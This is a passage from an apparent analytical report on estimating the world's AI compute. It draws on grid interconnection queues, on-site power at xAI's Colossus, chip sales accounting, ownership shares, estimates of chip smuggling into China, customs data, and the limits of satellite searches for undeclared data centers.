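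- Of the projects under review, 13 percent get built. Nexithon Technologies gives this as the share of American power plants and storage projects that applied for a grid connection between 2000 and 2020 and were eventually built, from figures by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.
- Three quarters of the requests without any studies are duplicates or drop out early, and 13 percent of the rest get built.

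| Stage in April 2026 | Requested | Share built | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 3.25% | 10.4 GW |
| Under review | 93.7 GW | 13% | 12.2 GW |
| Requirements met | 22 GW | 55% | 12.1 GW |
| Approved, not yet running | 3.2 GW | 100% | 3.2 GW |
| Running | 5.9 GW | 100% | 5.9 GW |
| Total | 445.8 GW | 9.8% | 43.8 GW |

Data centers would account for about 39 GW of the result. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 28 GW of IT power, some of which would run ordinary cloud services or mine cryptocurrency.

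None of these shares is based on the track record of Texas data centers, and the first row has the least evidence. The total would rise to 75 GW if 13 percent of all the unstudied requests were built, and fall to 33 GW if none were. ERCOT considered its own discount, a "realization rate" based on how many earlier projects had started up as expected, but decided to plan around the loads that qualify for Batch Zero.

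The contracts suggest that the statewide estimate of 44 GW may be too low. AEP Texas has 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, and Oncor put 45 GW into Batch Zero. Together, these total 86 GW, about twice the estimate. AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources, so much of this load could arrive late.

The count of running load is also unreliable. Nexithon Technologies reports that ERCOT classed 10 GW of Oncor's load as energized in September, more than ERCOT had observed running in all of Texas in April. New sites opened in between, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The larger figure more likely counts the full requested size of sites where only the first buildings draw power.

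In *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Janosov (2026) looked for land whose climate, terrain and access to power lines resemble those of existing hyperscale sites. Using two related methods, he estimates that the whole country could host 24 to 106 GW. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of the data center load that developers have requested in Texas alone.

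Janosov's ceiling is probably too low, though. He puts current American hyperscale load at 4.5 to 5 GW, while Epoch AI's database lists 15.7 GW of IT power at sites mostly in the United States. His method also relies on new sites resembling old ones, but developers have been moving to places like Abilene that had no large data centers before. The method supports the view that most of the queue won't be built, but it can't show how much will be.

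### Power made on site

A data center that generates all its own electricity needs no interconnection request or contract for grid power, and it adds nothing to the load that the grid operator has to forecast. An analyst who relied only on the interconnection queue would therefore miss it. The American Public Power Association notes that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, although they may have to register with the state commission.

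Sites that use both sources are more common and easier to misjudge. If a campus takes 300 MW from the grid and generates 200 MW itself, its utility records show only 300 MW of the 500 MW it uses. But adding grid and on-site capacity can overstate a site's power use, because some owners run turbines only until the grid connection is ready and then keep them as backup. In that case, the site may never use more than 300 MW.

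On-site gas turbines still show up in air permits and images. They are larger than backup diesels and usually stand in rows facing the same way, so they are easy to spot in a sharp image. They also need a gas pipeline, and building one leaves visible marks on the ground and a separate set of records.

In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM to write rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. PJM's filings should therefore include more information about those sites.

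### Colossus in Memphis

The AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with both grid power and its own turbines. FAS compared images of the site with documents from the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water.

In July 2024 the utility published a Google Earth image on which it had labeled an existing substation to the northeast as 8 MW and a future one to the northwest as 150 MW. FAS judged from the size of the third substation, to the southeast, that it was another 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would get 150 MW more that fall. Of the first 150 MW, 142 came through the new northwestern substation and 8 through the old one.

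The difference between 142 and 150 MW may be weaker evidence that estimates from images are only approximate than FAS takes it to be. The 150 MW label seems to give the substation's capacity, whereas 142 MW is what the utility needed from it to reach the agreed total. The three substations add up to 308 MW, within 3 percent of the 300 MW that xAI was due to receive.

Epoch AI's cooling model produced estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The published capacity is 300 MW. FAS counts this as agreement, but a range that wide would include almost any plausible figure. The substation estimate was much more precise because the utility had already labeled two of the substations.

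The substations and fans could not show how much power xAI was generating for itself. According to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. In the spring of 2025, aerial photographs from a flight commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 turbines. The center put their combined capacity at 421 MW. The utility was supplying 150 MW at the time, so its records covered well under half of the site's power capacity.

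The county health department held that turbines needed no permit if they stayed in place for less than 364 days, although FAS calls the extra turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits. Because the law was unsettled, the photographs could show how many turbines there were but not whether they were legal.

After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines. In July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 247 MW. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12, which is within the permitted number, but it can't show whether they met their emission limits. The permitted turbines average about 16 MW each and the earlier 35 averaged 12 MW, so an analyst who multiplied a count by the wrong model's rating could be off by a third.

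In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule rejecting the exemption for temporary turbines. By then the dispute had spread across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power the newer Colossus 2. In February, lawyers for the civil rights group NAACP gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines there, which they said were running without an air permit.

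### Where the records are closed

Most of these methods depend on American disclosure rules. Epoch AI warns that access to published permits varies between local governments in the United States and even more between countries, and that without permits it can't predict a site's development as far ahead.

China requires an energy review before construction of large projects, and provincial authorities post some of the approvals, which can include the expected yearly electricity use. A data center approved for 500 million kilowatt-hours a year would average 57 MW over the year's 8,760 hours. If that average is 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, the site could draw between 71 and 95 MW. China has no public grid-connection queue to check this estimate against, and an approval doesn't show who will use the building.

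In the Gulf, outsiders depend mostly on company announcements and images. FAS identified a white-roofed power station next to the Ajman site as belonging to the state utility, Etihad Water and Electricity. But it had no public filing that gave the data center's share of the power, and the 100 MW figure came from Khazna.

Intelligence analysts have studied a power grid without access to its records before. In 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonek* printed a photograph of the control room of the Urals power system in Sverdlovsk. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt of the CIA describes how Charles Reeves, an engineer from the utility Boston Edison, used the wall diagram in the photograph to work out how the region's power stations and lines were connected. The analysts then combined this with Soviet articles and other reports to estimate how much electricity reached the nuclear plants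 in the Urals, including the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

Enrichment at that time took enormous amounts of electricity, so a limit on the plant's power was also a limit on the uranium it could produce. The same reasoning works for a data center, but the conversion from power to computing is less stable. An enrichment plant needed about the same energy per kilogram from one year to the next, while a megawatt of Nvidia's newest chips does more than twice as much computing as a megawatt of the previous generation.

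## Counting chips from sales, shipments and tenders

Power records cover one site at a time, and in many countries outsiders can't get them. Top-down estimates of the world's AI compute start instead from chip companies' accounts. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and most of them publish accounts every quarter.

For each chip model, the calculation is:

Chips sold = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ its average price

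Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, splits its data center revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue to estimate chip numbers, because networking revenue comes from cables and switches. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by model, so Epoch AI estimates each model's share from what the company tells investors and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

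### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed a lot about which chips it sold. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a weakened chip designed to comply with American export controls on China. That was about 13 percent of compute revenue, which puts the total at about $35 billion. Nvidia attributed nearly 70 percent of compute revenue to Blackwell chips. The remaining $5.9 billion or so came from the older H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

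| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $37,200 | 659,000 | 2.5 | 1,650,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 1 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 61,000 |
| Total | $35 billion | | 1,293,000 | | 1,941,000 |

The prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Its range for Blackwell is $33,000 to $42,000, so the same revenue could represent between 583,000 and 742,000 chips. The H20's low rating is based on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which equates almost $18 billion of H20s to around 220,000 H100e.

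H20s made up 31 percent of the quarter's chips but only 3 percent of its compute. An estimate of computing power based on a news report that gives only the number of chips sent to China could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

A few percent of the revenue comes from software and cloud services, and Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers. An eight-chip H100 server costs roughly 38 percent more than its chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips. Most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, and Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for the servers Nvidia sells directly.

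Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million of the older chips, about 8 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 percent too few. These errors partly cancel, so the model's total in H100e is about 7 percent too low.

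### Chips made for one buyer

Google designs its own TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so the sales appear in Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 65 percent of that came from custom AI chips, and that Google accounted for most of the custom-chip revenue, about $12 billion.

No list price exists for a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the parts:

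Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v7 that costs Broadcom $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60 percent margin. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000, close to two outside estimates, but one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. The same revenue would imply 50 percent more chips at $8,000 each than at $12,000.

The mix of chip models can matter even more. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume faster switches to new TPU generations, according to its *Changelog*. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but their total compute by 36 percent.

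The largest published error was Epoch AI's estimate, in early January 2026, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had started from about a million chips at the campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, then scaled up for the chips it thought Amazon had elsewhere. The two campuses turned out to hold a much larger share of the total than it had assumed. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the median, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, but this estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed figure.

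### Memory and packaging as a ceiling

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. It also needs advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor with thousands of fine connections. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the HBM, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the packaging. Their output limits how many chips anyone can sell:

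Maximum number of chips = memory available ÷ memory per chip

A memory supply of 288 million gigabytes would be enough for one million of Nvidia's B300s, the later version of Blackwell, or about two million H200s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the four leading American AI chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the tighter limit. The four companies used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and the shortage is expected to last through 2027. But they used only about 11 percent of the most advanced processor wafers, which also go into phones and computers, so wafer output is a much weaker guide to the number of AI chips.

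A chip sales estimate must be wrong if it requires more memory than the world produced. Epoch AI's estimate passes this test, but only narrowly for late 2025, which leaves little room for a large undercount. The test isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI calculates memory use from its own chip counts. It also has to account for timing, because Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns memory to the quarter in which manufacturers used it, which is before the finished chips were sold.

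### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers, and analysts estimate how much each one buys. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 percent of that revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13 percent, Amazon and Google for about 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 to 8 percent.

The accounts constrain these guesses. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought that unlikely and raised the figure.

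The largest customers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. If h is their combined share of the market and d is their discount, the correction is:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Buyers who together make up half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 percent receive 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the market average. Microsoft's 21 percent share of the quarter above, excluding H20s, is about 410,000 H100e.

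CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, provides a rare check on the power figures used for individual sites. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's usual method, which multiplies server power by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment, gives 1,454 watts. From CoreWeave's later power disclosures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, its fleet would have earned $4.93 billion that year, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

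Top-down and bottom-up estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI takes its chip count for xAI from its site estimates for the two Colossus campuses. Its site estimates, in turn, often take the chip type from its data on owners' purchases. If the two methods agree about a company, that may be partly because they share data.

### The latest totals

Chip makers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* breaks down the last quarter of that year, when Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e, Google 976,000 and Huawei 132,000, out of a total of about 4.5 million. Epoch AI leaves out some smaller chip families, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, and thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock.

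Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Google's suppliers are currently growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e, twice as much as in the quarter before. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips, its newest generation, by the end of its July quarter, so its accounts can't yet be used to count them.

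If total sales have kept to the 2.5-fold trend since the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The sites Epoch AI has located hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's compute, which would be about 19 million H100e. Those sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, so they would average around 1,230 H100e per megawatt, almost the same as Abilene. This check is rough, but it would have exposed a large mismatch between the sales and site figures.

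Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the compute sold, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, about 25 percent of the total, and roughly three quarters of Google's compute was in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The owner is the company that controls the chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle as Oracle's.

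*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used an earlier release of these data and found that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had a named corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million had other owners, including some known smaller companies. The paper calls the units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia through official channels and 710,000 from Huawei, a total of about 1.11 million, which is almost the same as the paper's figure for China.

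### Why located sites fall short of sales

Koopmanschap and Barten could attribute 78 percent of the compute to an owner, but the sites Epoch AI had located held only 15 percent of it in November 2025. That share is now 46 percent, but the wide interval around it means that between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI compute is at sites not in the database.

Part of any such gap consists of chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The server then has to be delivered to its owner and installed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that this takes one quarter, and so estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, 4 million fewer than had been sold.

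The difference is large because sales are growing so fast. If the total stock grows at the same steady rate as sales, the share that is not yet running is:

Share in transit = 1 − 1 ÷ (growth during the delay)

Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 1.26 times a quarter, so with a delay of one quarter, 20 percent of all the compute ever sold is still in transit. With a delay of two quarters, the share would be 37 percent. CoreWeave had cut its delay to about five weeks by the end of 2025, which would leave 9 percent in transit. Epoch AI states its coverage as a share of deployed compute, so it has already tried to exclude chips in transit. If installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes, less compute is running than it estimates, and the located sites make up a larger share of it.

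Nvidia's unsold inventory can't explain a gap between the sales total and the site total, because it is counted in neither. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites a report that about 700,000 H200s were in inventory at the start of 2026.

Much of the rest comes from Epoch AI's rules for choosing sites. With a few exceptions, the database leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, although many were full of H100s by then and owners can install new chips in old halls. It also prioritizes the largest sites, so a cloud company with 30 MW in a rented building may be missing even if it openly advertises its chips.

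The owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other" hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, and many of them operate openly. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies and the national projects that Nvidia calls sovereign AI, which accounted for 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. Tesla is also in this group, even though it told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips for training.

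Some of the gap may not be real. The sales total includes chips that owners have since scrapped, because Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, and both totals have wide margins of error.

The located share tripled in 13 months, while the total more than doubled. The share rose because Epoch AI searched more widely and very large new campuses, which are the easiest to find, came into operation. This rapid change is the best reason not to read the gap as a measure of secrecy, since data center owners didn't become three times as open in that time.

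### China's official purchases and Huawei's output

Ownership is least clear in China, where Epoch AI treats all buyers as a single group. Federal Reserve staff (2026) regard the available data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound and omit China from a chart of planned expansion to 2030 because they have too little information on its plans.

The Chinese chip designer Cambricon reported sales of 117,436 units in its 2025 annual report. From the revenue of its other products, Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of those were small chips for other devices. That leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 AI chips, equivalent to about 29,000 H100e at 0.26 H100e each. The annual report establishes how many chips the company sold, but not who is using them. Bloomberg's figure of 500,000 units for 2026 is a production target.

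Huawei is much larger and does not publish a comparable figure, so estimates come from analysts, the press and the American government. For 2024, the news site 36Kr, SemiAnalysis and the investment research firm Bernstein put its output of 910B chips at 400,000 to 450,000, while the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. Estimates for 2025 differed more. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein gave a breakdown by model, Bloomberg reported a figure for the newer 910C alone, and the US Commerce Department gave one total for all Ascend chips. Epoch AI's estimate stays close to SemiAnalysis's, which is the most detailed. The last column gives each estimate in H100e, at 0.35 per 910B and 0.77 per 910C.

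| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 556,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 392,000 |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 | 231,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | 70,000 to 154,000 |

Bernstein's count is only 13 percent lower than SemiAnalysis's, but it implies about 30 percent less compute because it includes fewer of the stronger chip. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would explain much of the difference, since a teardown of a 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown is good evidence of where that chip's parts came from, but it can't show how many more Huawei has.

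Records of memory shipments can help check chip estimates. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American controls closed that market. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so if Huawei got all of them, it had enough for 875,000 chips. The higher estimates for 2025 were therefore physically possible.

For 2026, Epoch AI builds its estimate of Huawei's output from the memory available for each chip:

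| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million units, the same number that the *Wall Street Journal* reported Huawei expects to ship. The match is only limited support for the estimate, because half of the total comes from another press report of Huawei's plans. The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100e of compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, that share would reach only 6 percent.

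Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Estimating smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI produced the figure by estimating the flow of smuggled chips both where it began and where it ended.

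The first estimate starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e, almost 90 percent of it in two cases:

- **Supermicro.** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, and implies that most of the rest did too. A court has yet to test most of these claims.
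- **Megaspeed.** Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The records show that 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, not that they are in China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's opaque ownership may have ties to China.

Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Its median assumption is that journalists and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, a figure that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by one quarter gives 1.1 million H100e, but the published median with this method is about 530,000 because Epoch AI discounts each case for the chance that the chips never reached China.

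The second estimate counts chips sold by vendors inside China, where reselling these chips is legal, so vendors can look for customers fairly openly. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, following *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS. For 2024 the ranges are 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The middle values on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, multiply to about 118,000 chips. CNAS's own estimate for the year was 140,000, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI also adds chips that users import without a vendor, and its median for this second estimate is about 700,000 H100e for both years combined.

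The two estimates are close, but both are so uncertain that they were unlikely to conflict. Both cover the same chips, so adding them would double-count. The allegations are stronger evidence that large-scale smuggling exists than the model is for the total number of chips smuggled.

### Customs records

The exporting and importing countries should both record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

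The mismatch is good evidence that something was wrong with the Malaysian paperwork, and Epoch AI considers it consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price of the Supermicro servers, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. But customs categories for servers also cover ordinary machines, and countries may record the origin of goods differently. Some of these servers probably also appear in the diversion cases.

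Records from only one side of a trade are weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier. The Taiwanese figures don't show whether those systems stayed in Malaysia, which was building many data centers of its own at the time.

Epoch AI also uses customs data to estimate where chips have ended up, regardless of who owns them. It estimates that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share is lower in the ownership data, where official purchases and Huawei chips total 1.12 million H100e, under 6 percent of the world total. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises that share to about 9 percent.

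### Tenders, approvals and planned sites

Unlike sales figures, Chinese investment approvals and tenders can name both a site and its chips. An approval shows that an authority has let a project go ahead and records what its developer said about it. A tender shows that a buyer has gone further and asked for bids on particular equipment. An award notice adds the supplier's name and often a price. None of these documents shows that the equipment arrived, which matters most when the supplier can't legally import the chips.

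Bloomberg's 2025 investigation of planned data centers in China's western deserts relied on documents like these. It found that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers, mostly in Xinjiang. The documents are strong evidence that developers planned to use restricted chips and were willing to say so in writing. They don't show that the developers had the chips or a way to get them. The number is close to CNAS's estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024, so filling these sites would have taken a very large share of the illegal supply.

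Satellite images might not answer the question either. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, 115,000 H100s would need about 169 MW of IT power, or less than 5 MW per site on average. Epoch AI's coverage is already patchy for much larger sites, although several small projects in one compound would be easier to see.

News reports have also linked the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek to a data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Analysts can use such reports to choose a city to search, but not to count installed chips. The VNET site that Cottier and Bye compared with Horinger is also in Ulanqab, but the city is a major data center hub, so the shared location is very weak evidence that DeepSeek uses that site.

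## Searching for a site nobody has declared

The searches described so far began with a lead, such as a press report, a permit or a record of chip purchases. For an undeclared site, there may be none. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centers will be so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them. The searcher then has to start from physical evidence and distinguish the site from ordinary buildings that resemble it.

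### What a site looks like at four sizes

How hard an undeclared site is to find depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100 equivalents, and assume about one megawatt for every thousand H100s. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, each site would draw about 50% more power.

| Size | IT power | Visible cooling | Ordinary sites that resemble it |
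|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or about 55 air-cooled chillers | Cloud data centers, smelters, large bitcoin mines |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | A group of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Smaller data centers, paper mills, university campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial buildings |

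The largest of these is the 100 MW example site from earlier sections. It has few lookalikes, but cryptocurrency mines are among them. The EIA has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with an estimated total of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each.

A data center with 10,000 H100e can be as small as 2,000 square meters, a fiftieth of the size of the Ajman facility, but a searcher can recognize it by its cooling equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore call a group of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building anomalous. But the country has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, and 3 percent of them is still more than 170,000. The searcher therefore has to distinguish a tall array standing on the ground from the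 small rooftop tower that an office block might have.

Even that distinction disappears at 1,000 H100e. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would normally use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. A data center of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Power records become less useful in much the same way. A data center draws a large, steady load day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW customer but couldn't tell from the load alone whether it was running AI chips or a paper mill. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 of the world's data centers exceeded 10 MW, and that between 10,000 and 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW. They thought the first range was probably too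 low because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

### How small a site an image search can find

The main evidence for a detection floor at 10 MW comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

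This shows that an image search can find sites of more than 10 MW, but not at what size such searches start to fail. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so this classifier's lower limit could be anywhere in that range. The four misses are also weak evidence that it can't find smaller sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would still miss four out of four about 6 percent of the time.

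Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites that the classifier found, and that number matters a great deal. If a classifier finds all n sites in a test, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is:

Highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A classifier that finds all 10 sites in a test sample could still be missing up to 26 percent of all such data centers, at 95 percent confidence. The limit falls to about 10 percent with 30 sites and 3 percent with 100, if it finds them all. The test sites must also have been known already, and known sites are probably easier to recognize than one whose owner has tried to disguise it.

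Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single open study can't set a lower limit on the size of site that can be detected, because more effort might reveal smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have better methods than outside researchers. They think the limit is much higher for sites whose owners try to hide them. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect sites at the top of that range to be difficult to conceal.

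The floor is also a limit on power, and its equivalent in compute changes with the chips. The ratios from the earlier sections give these results:

| Chips | H100e at a 10 MW site | Power needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, as at Horinger | 4,800 | 208 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 10,000 | 100 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as at Abilene | 12,400 | 81 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin | 28,200 | 35 MW |

A 10,000-H100e site with Rubin chips would need about 3.5 MW, close to the power of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. The same compute from Huawei chips would need about 21 MW. Export controls that keep Chinese developers on less efficient chips therefore make an undeclared Chinese site easier to see.

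### Why most alarms would be false

A classifier has to find the real sites without flagging other buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often Clymer's classifier raises a false alarm. In a wide search, that rate matters more than the miss rate, because almost none of the buildings are data centers.

The following example uses illustrative inputs, not measurements. Suppose that a country has a million large roofs and that 100 of them cover undeclared AI data centers. A good classifier flags 95 percent of the real sites and only 1 percent of the other buildings:

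- Real sites flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Other buildings flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.9 percent

More than 99 in 100 alarms are false. For half of them to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary buildings. By the formula above, showing that a classifier is that accurate would require testing it on about 31,000 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm.

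Adding a second kind of evidence helps far more than slightly improving the classifier. Suppose a check of night-time thermal images keeps 90 percent of the real sites and 5 percent of the other flagged buildings, and a check of power records then keeps 80 percent of the remaining real sites and 5 percent of the remaining other buildings. Together, the two checks would keep 72 percent of the real sites and 0.25 percent of the other buildings.

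| Stage | Real sites left | Other buildings left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large roofs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the image classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After thermal images | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| After power records | 68 | 25 | 73% |

The final list has 93 addresses, few enough to study one by one, but the filtering has removed 32 of the 100 real sites. A searcher who needs to find every site would have to keep a longer list.

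The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that a building falsely flagged by one is no more likely than others to be falsely flagged by the next. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a building's appearance and its power load as independent. That seems too generous, because a factory with large chillers is also likely to have a large, steady load. If 30 percent of the falsely flagged buildings run hot at night, instead of 5 percent, about 3,000 false alarms remain after the thermal step, and fewer than 3 percent of the candidates on the list are true detections. Evidence of a different type, such as a chip shipment traced to a nearby town, would be less likely to share these errors.

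Image resolution may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Checking all 10,094 flagged buildings with sharp images at $500 each would cost about $5 million, far less than the $120 million needed to cover the whole contiguous United States. But the first pass would have to use cheaper, coarser images, which may not show the cooling equipment that a classifier needs.

### Data centers under the sea

A searcher who looks only for roofs would miss an underwater data center. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed and how others might find out.

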